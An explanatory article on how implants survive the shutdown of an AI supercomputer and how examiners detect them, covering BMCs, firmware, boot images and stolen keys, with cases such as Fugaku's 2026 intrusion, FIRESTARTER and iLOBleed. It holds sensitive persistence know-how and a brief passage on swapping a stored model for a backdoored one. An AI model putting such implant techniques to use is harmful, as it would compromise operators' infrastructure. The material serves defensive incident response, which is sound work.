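# Trusting an AI supercomputer again after an earlier compromise: how hidden changes survive a shutdown and how they are detected

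## The concern and the parts of an AI supercomputer

An AI supercomputer is a large group of servers, joined by fast networks, that an organisation uses to train and run AI models. Switching it off clears much of its memory, but every server contains dozens of small memories that keep their contents for years without electricity. These memories store the programs that start the machine. An adversary who once controlled the machine may have altered those programs, the files on its disks, or the chips themselves. Any such change that remains when the machine restarts is a *residual compromise*. The code or circuitry that the adversary added or altered is an *implant*.

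A residual compromise does harm only if it meets three conditions. The change must survive the shutdown period, the time the machine is out of service, whether or not every part has lost power. The people who examine the machine must miss it. It must also be able to act after the restart, either at once or when a trigger arrives, such as a date, a network message or a particular input.

Many intrusions fail to meet one of these conditions. A malicious program that ran only in a server's working memory is gone once that memory loses power. A swapped operating-system file survives on disk, but anyone with a clean copy can find it by comparison. Code that needs commands from an outside computer may survive undetected but do nothing if the operators have closed every route by which commands could arrive. A defender therefore needs to defeat only one condition to stop any one implant, but doesn't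 know which implants exist and so has to consider whether each part of the machine could hold one.

The simplest case is a computing centre that stops its machine after a break-in. The Japanese research institute Riken did this with its Fugaku supercomputer in November 2026, after an intrusion left unauthorised software on some servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*. An operator in that position at least has logs, knows how the machine looked before, and can often date the intrusion. A second-hand machine may have had several earlier owners, and its buyer has no logs and nothing to compare it with except what the manufacturer publishes.

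If a government has seized a machine, or a hostile party has held and returned it, the adversary had physical access to it, possibly for months, and could also have changed boards and chips that a remote intruder cannot touch. A machine that has only been paused for a long time may have no known adversary, but somebody may have broken in unnoticed before the pause or gained access to the racks during it. Researchers may also have published flaws in its firmware while nobody was installing the fixes.

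### One server, part by part

The DGX H100, an AI server from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a typical example. Two ordinary processors (CPUs) run the operating system. Eight accelerators (GPUs), with 640 GB of memory in total, do the arithmetic for training, and four switch chips connect them to one another. Eight network cards connect the server to other servers, and two more connect it to storage and management. The server also has ten drives and six power supplies.

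The board also holds a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own processor, memory and network socket, and it lets administrators monitor the server remotely, turn it on and off, and replace its firmware. Firmware is software stored in a component's own permanent memory that runs before or beneath the operating system.

Manufacturers publish lists of what each part retains without power, largely so that customers can dispose of old machines without leaking data. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, another GPU server, has seven entries for memory that loses its contents without power and more than thirty for memory that keeps them. It leaves out the GPUs, but NVIDIA's firmware lists cover them. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.12.1* gives version numbers for about twenty separate pieces of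 firmware in one server, and NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* includes the network cards and individual drive models.

| Part | Loses without power | Keeps without power |
|---|---|---|
| CPUs and main memory | Running programs, data, keys in use | Almost nothing; the start-up firmware is on a separate chip |
| Start-up firmware chip (BIOS or UEFI) | Nothing | The code that sets up the server (32 MB in Dell's machine) and its settings |
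| BMC | Its running programs | Its own start-up code and operating firmware (an 8 GB chip in Dell's machine) |
| GPUs and their switch chips | The model and data in use | Firmware |
| Network cards | Traffic in transit | Firmware |
| Drives | Data in the drive's working memory | Operating system, users' files, the drive's own firmware |
| Power supplies and power-control chips | Momentary readings | Small programs, some only tens of kilobytes long |
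| Security chip (TPM) | Working data | Encryption keys |

Dell's statement also says that ordinary software on the server can write to the firmware memory of the built-in network chip and the power supplies during normal operation. The main start-up chip has only software write protection, and the recovery copy of the start-up firmware has none, although writes to it go through the BMC. A part's obscurity is therefore no reason to assume it is unchanged. This doesn't prove that an adversary could get working code into a power supply, however, because a component may check new firmware before accepting it.

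### Off, rebooted and unplugged

A server that is turned off usually still has power. The DGX H100 needs three working power supplies to start, and with fewer, according to NVIDIA, only the BMC is available. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that administrators can push new firmware to a server through its BMC while the server is off. An intruder who controls the BMC can do the same.

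So "off" describes only the main processors, and the BMC may still be running. "Dormant" describes an implant that is present but not acting. The two are independent, so a server can run at full load with a dormant implant in a network card, or be off while an implant in its BMC is active.

NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* shows that restarts also differ in how much of the server they reset. New BMC firmware takes effect when the BMC resets. New start-up firmware needs a cold reset of the whole server. New code in the power-control logic and in the chips that check other firmware takes effect only after someone disconnects every power supply from the mains.

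The same distinction determines how long an implant lasts. Rebooting the operating system doesn't clear the BMC's working memory, so an implant that exists only there could survive repeated reboots, or a year out of service, if the server stays plugged in. Nutanix's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* (2023) lists how to clear each memory in a group of servers built by Supermicro. The BMC's working memory clears after about ten seconds without mains power. The small memory that holds settings clears after two minutes without mains or battery power. The start-up firmware chip keeps its contents without power, so it must be erased directly with a device called a programmer.

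### From one server to a cluster

NVIDIA's *Major Components* describes a mid-sized installation of 127 DGX H100 servers in 38 racks, with 1,016 GPUs in total. Counting only the GPUs, their switch chips, the network cards and the drives, each server has 32 devices with their own firmware, so the installation has 4,064. Fugaku has 158,976 computing nodes, according to TechRadar's *Japanese supercomputer hit by suspected cyberattack*, though each node is far simpler than a DGX H100 server.

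The switches between the servers are computers too. NVIDIA has operators update a BMC, start-up firmware, four programmable logic chips and an operating system in the switch trays of its GB200 racks, all of which persist without power. NVIDIA's component list *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (July 2026) also includes the firmware of the shelves that supply power to the rack.

A few ordinary servers manage the rest of the machines. Users sign in on login servers, a scheduler decides which job runs where, and other management servers distribute the operating system. These servers' disks hold accounts, passwords, job scripts and master copies of software. The master copies matter more than any single node because operators set up machines in groups. The steps in NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* assign software images, start-up options and BMC passwords to whole categories of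 server. If an adversary alters a category's image, every server in that category receives the alteration the next time it installs from the image, even if its own drives were wiped first.

Shared storage holds training data, users' files and the models. A model is mostly a long list of numbers called parameters, and 70 billion of them at two bytes each take up 140 GB. An adversary who can write to a model's file can replace it with a backdoored model, which behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. This doesn't require compromising the hardware, and the backdoor remains in the file even if the owner copies it to a new machine.

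### From the first instruction to a running job

The start-up sequence differs in detail between designs, but on a typical server it runs as follows.

1. Mains power arrives and the BMC starts from its own chip. Chamorro and Weekly, in *Cloudflare’s approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, note that this often happens as soon as the system has power, before the main processors have done anything.
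2. An operator turns the server on. The CPUs run a little code that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon, then the start-up firmware, which prepares the memory and finds the GPUs, network cards and drives. Those devices start their own firmware.
3. The start-up firmware loads a small program, the bootloader, from a drive or over the network. The bootloader loads the core of the operating system.
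4. The operating system loads its drivers, including the one that controls the GPUs, and the server joins the cluster.
5. The scheduler sends a job. The job's software opens the model file on shared storage, copies it into GPU memory and begins to compute.

Each stage of start-up depends on the one before it, because the earlier code has full control of the machine when it loads the later code. For example, a program in the operating system that inspects the start-up firmware reads the firmware chip through hardware that the firmware configured. Altered firmware may therefore be able to supply a clean copy in place of the real contents. Secure boot, in which each stage runs the next only if it carries an accepted signature, has the same dependence. An altered bootloader can skip the check on the operating system, and everything afterwards will look normal. Measured boot records a hash of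 each piece of code before running it, so that an outsider can examine the record. The chain has to start with a component that everyone assumes is sound, called the root of trust.

The BMC can interfere with the boot chain from outside it. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a commonly used BMC firmware package. Once they controlled the BMC, they changed the server's start-up options and entered its operating system without a password. They also confirmed that they could switch off secure boot by writing to the server's firmware chip. Researchers say in InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* that reinstalling the operating system would not remove an intruder with this access.

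This was a laboratory exercise, and the researchers worked with the firmware's maker, American Megatrends, on fixes. When Cloudflare checked its servers after an earlier set of BMC flaws, it found no malicious activity. The finding that matters for a restart is that a check beginning with the server's start-up firmware begins too late if the BMC is already compromised.

### Hashes, signatures and reference values

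Most checks on a suspect machine compare what is there with what should be there. A hash, which is a fixed-length number that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size, makes the comparison short. One widely used calculation, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash, written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit in a computer's memory, begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash as a given file.

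The 32 MB start-up chip in Dell's server holds about 268 million bits. A technician can copy them, compute the copy's hash and compare its 64 characters with the *reference value*, the known-good hash for that component and version. If the hashes match, the copy is identical to the reference. The hash can't identify the cause of a mismatch, which may be an implant, an unrecorded update or the server's own saved settings. Those settings often share the chip with the code and vary from machine to machine, so a careful comparison covers only the regions that should be constant.

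A digital signature shows where a file came from. The manufacturer computes the file's hash and signs the hash with a private key that only it has. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. With a release for its GB300 systems, NVIDIA supplies a signed firmware package, a signed file of reference values (a CoRIM, or concise reference integrity manifest), a certificate and a public key. It also issues a signed CoRIM for the ConnectX-8 network card.

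A valid signature is evidence only of origin. The BMC firmware with 18 vulnerabilities was the vendor's genuine product, and an unaltered copy would have matched its reference value. An adversary can sometimes exploit this by reinstalling an old version that has a known flaw and a valid signature, so the version number needs checking as well.

Reference values also have to reach the examiner by a route that the adversary never controlled. A list of good hashes stored on the suspect cluster has very little value, since whoever changed the firmware could have changed the list. If the suspect server calculates the hash, the result depends on every stage that ran before the calculation. Calculating it on a separate reader, attached to the chip while the server is unplugged, avoids this dependence.

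## Working out what the earlier adversary could reach

Reading every memory chip in a cluster on a separate reader is slow. If a technician needed fifteen minutes for each of the 4,064 devices in a 127-server installation, the job would take 1,016 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The examiner therefore starts by working out which parts the adversary could have changed.

Investigators start with the incident history, which shows which accounts, keys and rooms the adversary had access to, and between which dates. From it they draw up a list of the parts on which they have found signs of tampering, and a second list of every part the adversary could have altered, whether or not anyone has found a sign of it. The second list should determine what to distrust, because an adversary with administrator rights on a server can usually edit that server's logs. The first mainly helps investigators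 decide where to look first.

### From access to suspects

To build the second list, the examiner writes down each account, key or network position the adversary held and what it allowed them to alter. Some of the things they could alter control others, so the examiner adds those too and repeats this step until nothing new appears.

If an intruder had administrator rights on one DGX H100 server, the list of what they could reach includes its operating system, its start-up firmware, its BMC and the 32 devices counted earlier. If that server also holds the master software image for the cluster, the list grows to all 127 servers and their 4,064 devices. Because this multiplies the work by 127, it helps to establish early which servers distribute software to the rest.

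| Earlier access | What it normally allows the adversary to alter | What normally needs a further flaw or more access |
|---|---|---|
| User account | That user's files, job scripts and login settings; any shared models or data that the user may write to | Other users' private files, the operating system, firmware |
| Administrator on one server | Its operating system, drivers, logs and start-up settings; firmware in devices that accept updates from the operating system | Firmware for which the device demands a valid signature; other servers |
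| Administrator on the cluster's management servers | Master software images, accounts, keys, the scheduler, often the stored models; through these, every server that relies on them | Signed firmware; circuitry |
| Management network, which connects the BMCs | Power and start-up settings, and firmware on servers that are switched off, once the adversary can log in to the BMCs | Signed firmware; circuitry |
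| Physical possession | Drives, cables, cards and boards; firmware chips that software cannot write to; whole chips, by substitution | The internal circuitry of a genuine chip |
| Supplier | Parts before delivery; firmware and updates that carry the supplier's valid signature; the published reference values | Files and models that the owner adds later |
| Chip factory | The circuitry, and any code fixed in the silicon | The owner's files and models, except through the chip's behaviour |

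The rows can't be ranked from least to most access. A supplier can sign altered firmware, which an administrator can't do, but a supplier usually has no account on the customer's machine. If an adversary holds several kinds of access at once, the examiner combines the matching rows.

The right-hand column depends on protections that sometimes fail. If a component's installed version has a published flaw that lets an administrator bypass its signature check, the component belongs in the middle column for the period when that version was in use. The examiner therefore needs the firmware versions from the time of the intrusion as well as the current ones.

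A remote break-in usually leads to the kinds of access in the first four rows. The owner of a seized or returned machine has to assume that the adversary had physical possession of it, as does the buyer of a second-hand machine who can't establish who held it. The risks in the last two rows apply to every computer to some degree, because every computer has a maker. A break-in doesn't increase those risks unless the adversary has influence over the maker, and replacing the machine with a new one from the same maker wouldn't remove them.

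The dates of the intrusion narrow the list further. A software image that the owner wrote to offline storage before the adversary arrived is probably sound, while one written a day after the arrival may contain the adversary's changes. Investigators date an intrusion from the earliest trace they find, but the intruder may have arrived before that. If the earliest trace falls on the first day for which logs exist, the real starting date is unknown. The intruder's access ends only when the last stolen password or key stops working, which may be well after the operator disconnects the machine from the internet.

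### Fugaku, November 2026

The break-in at Fugaku shows how much an operator can establish about an intruder's reach in the first weeks. On 12 November 2026, the contractor that maintains Riken's system for operating the machine detected suspicious traffic, according to Jiji Press's *利用者の個人情報流出か＝理研、スパコン「富岳」など*. Riken investigated and dated the intrusion to 10–13 November. The intruder had started from a public web page showing the machine's operating status, entered the internal operations network and taken control of several servers there.

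Qazinform's *Japan suspends Fugaku supercomputer after unauthorized access, data leak feared*, citing the Kyodo news agency, described the affected system as the one used to access and manage the supercomputer. That puts the intrusion in the third row of the table, even though the entry point was only a status page.

According to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026), Riken found on 14 November that somebody had taken keys granting administrator access to the servers that make up Fugaku. Education minister Yoshihiro Seki reported this on 17 November. Riken has confirmed unauthorised or altered scripts on only some servers. Those servers belong on the list of parts with signs of tampering, but the list of parts the intruder could have altered has to include everything the keys gave access to.

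Riken's notice of 16 November gave the times of its response, which 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026) set out hour by hour.

| Time in Japan | Riken's action | After confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November, 16:33 | Confirmed the intrusion | – |
| 13 November, 22:07 | Isolated the system that the intruder had come through | 5 h 34 min |
| 14 November, 04:30 | Suspended Fugaku's service and blocked outside access | 11 h 57 min |
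| 14 November, 20:20 | Replaced the management keys | 27 h 47 min |
| 15 November, 16:18 | Notified users, stopped all jobs and revoked every user's login key | 47 h 45 min |

According to the timetable, the old management keys remained in place for almost 16 hours after Riken had blocked outside access. A person on the internet could presumably no longer use them during that time, but a program already running inside might have been able to. A cautious examiner would therefore assume that changes could have been made with those keys for about 116 hours, counting from the start of 10 November. There is no public evidence that anything inside used them after the block.

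Jobs also continued for nearly 36 hours after Riken suspended the service. At least part of the machine was evidently still computing, so its working memory did not clear on 14 November. The press accounts of Riken's notices don't report that it later disconnected the computing nodes from power. To rule out implants that exist only in memory, an examiner would need power records for each group of servers.

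A window of four or five days also does little to limit how many servers an intruder could have touched. A simple script that tried one key on ten nodes a second would get through all 158,976 of Fugaku's nodes in under four and a half hours. With AI, an intruder could also quickly do work that used to need a person's attention, such as adapting a change to different kinds of server. Japan's national cybersecurity office had warned businesses on 5 November that attackers were probably using AI to study and break into their targets, 日本時事新聞 reported. Riken hasn't said whether the Fugaku intruder used AI this way.

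### Keys that led to other machines

Many of Fugaku's users also work on other supercomputers and cloud services, and some kept credentials for these systems in their home directories, their personal storage areas. These were mostly SSH private keys, files that prove a user's identity to a remote computer. Riken said in its second notice, on 20 November, that it had found traces of somebody collecting and moving 430 such credentials, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026).

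Of these, 233 (54%) had no passphrase, so anyone with a copy of the file could use it immediately. The other 197 had one, which protects the key only until the thief guesses it. Riken found that the intruder had tried some of the credentials on other systems, which it hasn't named.

Riken can't cancel these keys. Each one gives access to systems at another organisation, and only that organisation can stop accepting it, so Riken asked users to revoke and replace their keys at every organisation that accepts them. For those organisations, the incident belongs in the first row of the table. A stranger may have had a genuine user's access since 10 November, and the organisations' logs would show what looks like that user logging in.

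Revoking the old key may not be enough at the destination. Someone who has logged in as a user can often add a key of their own to that user's list of accepted keys. The added key is a single line of text that survives restarts, so it counts as a residual compromise, but it contains no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect. Riken revoked every user's login key on Fugaku, not only the keys of users known to be affected. That deals with this possibility for ordinary accounts if the revocation also covered keys that the intruder had added.

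The incident also involved an AI supercomputer, Rikyu, which has 1,600 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in 400 nodes and which Riken had put into full operation on 14 October. Its users had records in the same authentication system as Fugaku's, and the intruder may have taken the names and email addresses of up to 375 of them. No published account reports tampering with Rikyu itself, and Riken's first notice did not make clear whether Riken had stopped the machine. An examiner would still want to know whether the intruder could write to the authentication system as well as read it, because someone who can add an account there may be able to log in to both machines.

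### How the picture changed

Riken's understanding of the incident changed twice in three weeks. In its first notice, Riken mentioned names, email addresses and user IDs for up to 4,222 Fugaku users. Four days later, after analysing the logs with the help of AI, it added postal addresses, affiliations, telephone numbers and records of which identity documents users had shown. It also gave the number of stolen credentials for the first time.

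Riken's explanation of the break-in also changed. On 16 November it listed fixing "the exploited software vulnerability" first among its planned measures. On 3 December it told an education ministry committee that there had been no such vulnerability and that the intruder had exploited a combination of several individual settings, as GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、原因は脆弱性ではなく「設定の組み合わせ」* (2026) reported.

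During a rebuild, an operator who believed the first explanation could have erased the servers, installed updated software and restored the old settings from a backup. Every program would have matched its reference value, but the restored settings would have reopened the way in. Those settings might be the ones the operator originally chose, so comparing them with an older copy wouldn't reveal the problem. Somebody has to review what the settings permit in combination.

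It also suggests keeping the list of suspects open while the investigation continues. A team that fixed its list on 16 November would have been relying on an explanation that Riken withdrew 17 days later.

### What the history puts under suspicion

The table gives roughly the following order of suspicion when applied to the public facts about Fugaku. This is an inference from press accounts, and Riken's investigators will know much more.

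1. The servers with unauthorised or altered scripts come first, along with the other operations servers that the intruder controlled. Their disks, accounts and scheduled tasks are all suspect.
2. Next come the things those servers manage: the authentication system, any master software images, the scheduler's settings and users' home directories. Research data belongs here too. Riken includes users' files among the material that the intruder may have taken, though it has found no concrete evidence that research results leaked.
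3. The servers that the stolen administrator keys opened are suspect even without traces. How far down the suspicion goes depends on whether an administrator on one of those servers could write to its firmware, and whether the operations network had a path to its management controllers.
4. Boards and chips come last. The public accounts describe a remote intruder and give no reason to think that anyone touched the hardware.

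The third group is the hardest to settle and could be by far the largest. Logs may show that nobody used a stolen key on a given server, but they are convincing only if the server had already sent them to a separate machine that the intruder couldn't alter. Otherwise, an entry may be missing because somebody deleted it.

Riken's conditions for restarting mostly concern the first two groups. It intends to separate public services from the management network, rebuild the affected servers, revise the network's configuration and introduce security measures that use AI. It has also promised to set up an investigation committee with outside experts and to divide emergency responsibilities more clearly between itself and its maintenance contractor. According to the second notice, it is preserving evidence from the compromised servers for specialists to examine.

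These plans address the known route and the known tampering. The press accounts don't mention checks on firmware or on the computing nodes. Riken may be carrying out such checks without announcing them, or may have evidence that the intruder never reached those parts. Outsiders can't tell which, and the answer determines whether rebuilding the affected servers is enough.

Fugaku was still out of service when GameBusiness.jp published its account on 5 December, three weeks after the suspension. Riken had given no date for its return and said it would decide once the measures were in place.

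### Whether an implant has outlasted a shutdown

Fugaku therefore can't yet serve as an example of an implant that survived a supercomputer's shutdown and acted after the restart. The altered scripts are the closest thing to one in the public record of the incident. Riken hasn't said whether any of them would have started automatically after a restart, and it plans to rebuild the servers that held them.

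The lack of a confirmed case here offers little reassurance, because an operator can report a surviving implant only after finding it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the checks were to find an implant. Suppose that five restarted machines each carried an implant in firmware, and that the checks on each machine had a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all five operators would report nothing is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the checks had a 90% chance of finding it, the figure would be 0.001%.

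A search limited to operating-system files has close to no chance of finding an implant in a network card, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the card is clean. It is much better evidence that no scripts were altered, because such a search can find altered scripts.

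## Where a change survives a shutdown and what wakes it

Where an implant is hidden determines which searches can find it and what removes it. Rebooting is the easiest remedy, followed by cutting the power, reinstalling the software, rewriting the firmware chips (reflashing) and replacing parts. If an operator picks a remedy that is too weak for the hiding place, the machine looks rebuilt but still contains the implant.

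The hiding places below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to clean. Intruders have used most of them in real attacks. Concern about the others, mainly GPU and network card firmware, is based on laboratory work or on what the design allows.

### Stolen credentials

The thief's copy of a password or key isn't on the machine, so nothing an operator does to the hardware affects it. The copy works until every system stops accepting it, which can depend on other organisations, as Riken found with the keys taken from Fugaku.

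Old credentials can easily escape notice, as they did when intruders at a US federal agency took over a Cisco firewall, which filters traffic between the agency's network and the internet. According to *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026), a report from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on an implant of that name, the intruders opened remote sessions linked to accounts that still existed but were no longer active. They could also read the firewall's administrator credentials, certificates and private keys. Cisco therefore tells owners of compromised firewalls to distrust the entire configuration and regenerate every key and certificate. Reinstalling the software and then loading the old configuration from a backup would restore the stolen keys.

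Many management controllers (BMCs) support IPMI, an older remote-management protocol that requires them to store each password in a form they can turn back into plain text. In the conference talk *Lights Out*, Moore (2026), head of the network-security company runZero, points out that anyone who can read a BMC's storage may therefore recover its passwords. If the operators gave a whole category of servers the same BMC password, an attacker who compromises one controller may get the password to all of them.

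Changing the passwords first seems the natural response, since it is quick. It fails if the software that checks passwords is itself compromised.

### Altered login software

A group that the security company Sygnia calls Velvet Ant, and links to China, exploited this. According to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*, Sygnia found that the group had spent nearly a decade inside the internal network of an organisation it didn't name. The earliest traces dated from 2016.

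The intruders replaced two parts of Linux, PAM and OpenSSH. Programs use PAM's modules to decide whether to let a user in, and administrators use OpenSSH to log in to a server remotely. According to The Hacker News, some of the altered PAM modules accepted a secret password, while others recorded the names and passwords of people logging in. The altered OpenSSH programs recorded credentials and every command typed, and had a hidden switch that turned the recording off.

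These were files on disk, so they would have survived a reboot or a loss of power, but not a reinstallation of the operating system from a clean source. Resetting the passwords would have achieved little, because the altered modules could record the new ones and would still have accepted the secret password. The Hacker News advises removing the altered programs before changing passwords. It also recommends testing any replacement in a laboratory, since a faulty login module can lock administrators out of their servers.

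Investigators found nine versions of the altered module. A scanner that recognises one version may miss the other eight, but a comparison with known-good copies from outside the suspect network would reveal all nine, because each differs from the original.

The affected part of the network had no direct connection to the internet. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) explained that the intruders reached it in stages, starting from internet-facing systems and moving through the rest of the organisation. One web server passed their commands into the isolated part. Many AI clusters have a similar layout, with an isolated interior and a few servers connected to both the interior and outside networks. The lack of a direct internet connection is therefore weak evidence that nobody got into such a cluster.

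### Boot images shared by all nodes

In many clusters, the computing nodes load their operating system over the network from a shared image each time they start. A restart therefore removes a change that an intruder made on one node, but reloads any change made to the image.

A change hidden in a shared image reaches every node that starts from it, but it is not especially difficult to remove. The operators build a new image from the suppliers' original packages, on a computer that the adversary never controlled. They then restart every node from the new image, since a node that keeps running still has the old programs in its memory.

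Finding out that the image needs replacing may be harder. An intruder can alter the image without editing it directly, because operators often make an image by setting up one server, checking that it works and copying its disk. If the intruder had already changed the login software on that server, the copy will include the change. The image will carry an authorised date, and its hash will match the one in the operators' records, because they calculated it after the change. Only a comparison with the suppliers' packages would reveal the problem.

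Fugaku is a near case, since the intruder controlled several operations servers, but Riken hasn't reported an altered boot image.

### A firewall implant that saved itself during shutdown

The firewalls and network switches around a cluster have their own operating systems and disks, but operators seldom examine them as closely as servers. FIRESTARTER, the implant in the federal agency's firewall, is a well-documented example of malware hiding in such a device. It also shows that how a device shuts down can matter more than how long it stays off.

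Cisco Talos (the firewall maker's research group) and CISA describe the same cycle. While the firewall is running, the implant exists only in working memory because it has deleted its file from the disk. When the firewall begins an orderly shutdown or reboot, the implant writes a copy of itself to a folder meant for logs and adds a few lines to the list of programs that run at start-up. After the restart, the firewall runs the copy, which loads itself into memory, restores the original list with its original date, and deletes its own file.

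An examiner who compares a running firewall's disk with its reference values could therefore find that every file matches. The process list offers one clue, but Cisco warns that the malicious process's name may change and that a legitimate process with the same name sometimes gets stuck, causing a false alarm.

Unplugging an infected firewall removes the implant because the implant has no time to write a copy of itself. The ordinary shutdown, reboot and reload commands don't remove it, according to Cisco. If an operator turned the firewall off with a command, the implant would return at the next start, even after a year in storage. An operator planning a restart would do well to find out how each device was last turned off.

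Patching didn't remove the implant either. The intruders installed FIRESTARTER before 25 September 2025, when CISA ordered federal agencies to patch the flaws that had probably let them in. The agency applied the patches, which closed the original way in, but the intruders used the implant to return in March 2026.

CISA and Cisco disagree about the remedy. CISA says unplugging the device is the only way to remove the implant's persistence. It wants the device disconnected from all its power supplies, including spares, for a minute while it is still running. Cisco strongly prefers reimaging, which means erasing the device and reinstalling everything. It advises against relying on unplugging because sudden power loss can damage the disk. Cisco Talos also says reimaging works on all affected devices.

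An owner can satisfy both sides of the disagreement by copying the device's memory, cutting the power, and then reimaging the device with a fixed version of the software. The copy has to come first because the memory may hold the only evidence of the implant, and cutting the power erases it. For that reason, CISA tells federal agencies to consult it before unplugging anything.

CISA had seen a successful FIRESTARTER infection in a real attack only on a Firepower device running one of Cisco's two firewall programs. This is weak evidence of how common such implants are, because owners had hardly any way to notice one.

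### Start-up firmware

Reinstalling the operating system or fitting new drives doesn't remove an implant in the start-up firmware.

LoJax, which the security company ESET described in 2018, was the first such implant researchers had found in a real attack. ESET attributed it to Sednit, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The intruders added a module to the start-up chip of Windows PCs. At each start, the module wrote a malicious program onto the Windows disk, so a replacement disk would be infected too.

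LoJax itself would be useless against an AI server that runs Linux, because the program it installed was for Windows, but such a server has much the same hiding place in the firmware chip on its board. A technician can remove an implant from the chip by rewriting it with a separate programming device while the server is unplugged, or by replacing the board. An update started from within the server is less reliable, because the update software runs on top of the firmware it is replacing.

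Even a correct rewrite of the start-up chip may not last if the BMC is compromised. The BMC can write to that chip, so it could put the implant back the next time anyone connects the server to the mains.

### The management controller

Moore explains that an implant on the BMC's own memory chip can survive all the usual remedies. Reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disks don't affect that chip. A firmware upgrade may also fail, because the BMC reports its own version number and an implant can make it report a false one.

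iLOBleed, which the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described in 2021, did this in real servers. It lived in iLO 4, the BMC that Hewlett Packard Enterprise built into two generations of its servers, and had probably been there since about 2020. When an administrator installed new firmware, the implant imitated the upgrade and stayed where it was. It could also erase the server's disks on command, Moore reports. Reinstalling the operating system after such an erasure would have left the implant ready to do it again.

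An operator can therefore trust the version number the BMC displays only after confirming by other means that the BMC is clean. The dependable remedy is to rewrite the whole chip with a separate programmer or replace the board.

A hash comparison needs to cover the whole chip, but it usually leaves out the part that stores settings. Moore found a flaw that makes it possible to hide an implant there. The affected BMCs accept a backup of their settings without checking a signature, and a tampered backup can place a file where the BMC will run it at every start. Resetting the BMC doesn't remove the file, and the firmware would still match its reference value because it is unaltered. Moore's team demonstrated this on about four generations of hardware, and nobody has reported an intruder using it.

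The server and its BMC can also reinfect each other. On some designs, a program with administrator rights on the server can create BMC accounts or load new BMC firmware over an internal connection that requires no BMC password. In the other direction, the BMC can present a disk for the server to start from, and researchers have shown that some BMCs can read and write part of the server's working memory. According to Moore, neither side checks the other's identity. If a team wipes the disks but turns the server on before reflashing the BMC, an implant in the BMC could get back onto the disks. It is safer to clean both the server and the BMC before either runs again.

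#### How many controllers are open to intruders

Moore's team scanned the internet for equipment of this kind in 2026. In the main count, 126,151 addresses answered, and 83,659 of them were BMCs. A second table in the same talk has a slightly smaller total and lists 82,455 BMCs. The team classed another 27,796 addresses as decoys, which imitate vulnerable equipment to attract attackers.

It also examined 130,448 devices on company networks, nearly all of them BMCs, and measured how many an attacker could easily exploit without a password.

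| | Public internet | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the comparison | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open without a password, through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a password, once the new flaws are included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

The second column is more relevant to an AI cluster, because its BMCs should be on a private network. The 29% figure doesn't apply to a single cluster, though. The servers in a 127-server installation normally have the same BMC model and firmware, so a given flaw would probably expose all of them or none.

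A separate weakness, public since 2013, is that the IPMI protocol gives anyone who supplies a valid user name a hash calculated from that user's password. An attacker can then test guesses against the hash on another computer without triggering a lockout. Moore found 24,129 BMCs and similar devices on the internet that gave out such a hash. The company Lava counted almost the same number, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). The protocol's specification includes this behaviour, so the main defences are to turn IPMI off, restrict who can reach it or use passwords that nobody could guess.

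These numbers count weaknesses rather than break-ins. Most of Moore's 123 confirmed findings are flaws that an intruder can use only after logging in. NVIDIA's security team turned the 18 flaws it found in BMC firmware into nine working exploits, but as part of its own research. There is less evidence of real attacks on BMCs. Apart from iLOBleed, Moore lists a 2018 ransomware campaign and a flaw in American Megatrends' BMC software that CISA added in 2025 to its catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited.

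These flaws are still a problem for a machine that has been out of service. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product families, including OpenBMC, an open-source package that Moore says NVIDIA and several other manufacturers build on. runZero expects fixes to arrive maker by maker as each disclosure period ends, so a server switched off in early 2026 will have none of them. Researchers are also finding such flaws faster, using methods that intruders can use too. Moore's team used AI models to help examine 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, processing 38 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in one month.

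### Drives, network cards and accelerators

Erasing a drive removes the files on it but not the firmware that reads and writes them. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported in 2015 that a highly skilled group it called Equation had rewritten the firmware of hard drives from several makers. The altered firmware survived reformatting and could keep a hidden storage area. Because this was done in a real espionage operation, an examiner who suspects a government adversary has some reason to worry about drives. Replacing them is the simplest remedy, and it is the usual one because drives wear out anyway.

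The case that network cards and GPUs could carry a change through a shutdown rests mostly on their design. They keep firmware without power and connect directly to the rest of the server. Moore describes another route, through the BMC, which requests identifying information from the network cards, power supplies and GPUs over an internal connection. Any part on that connection can reply without proving its identity, and errors in how some BMCs process the replies could let a malicious part attack the BMC. Moore's examples of such parts are a counterfeit component, a second-hand riser (a board that holds expansion cards) and a network card with compromised firmware. Buyers of used equipment should therefore be wary of reinstalling old cards in a server after its BMC has been cleaned.

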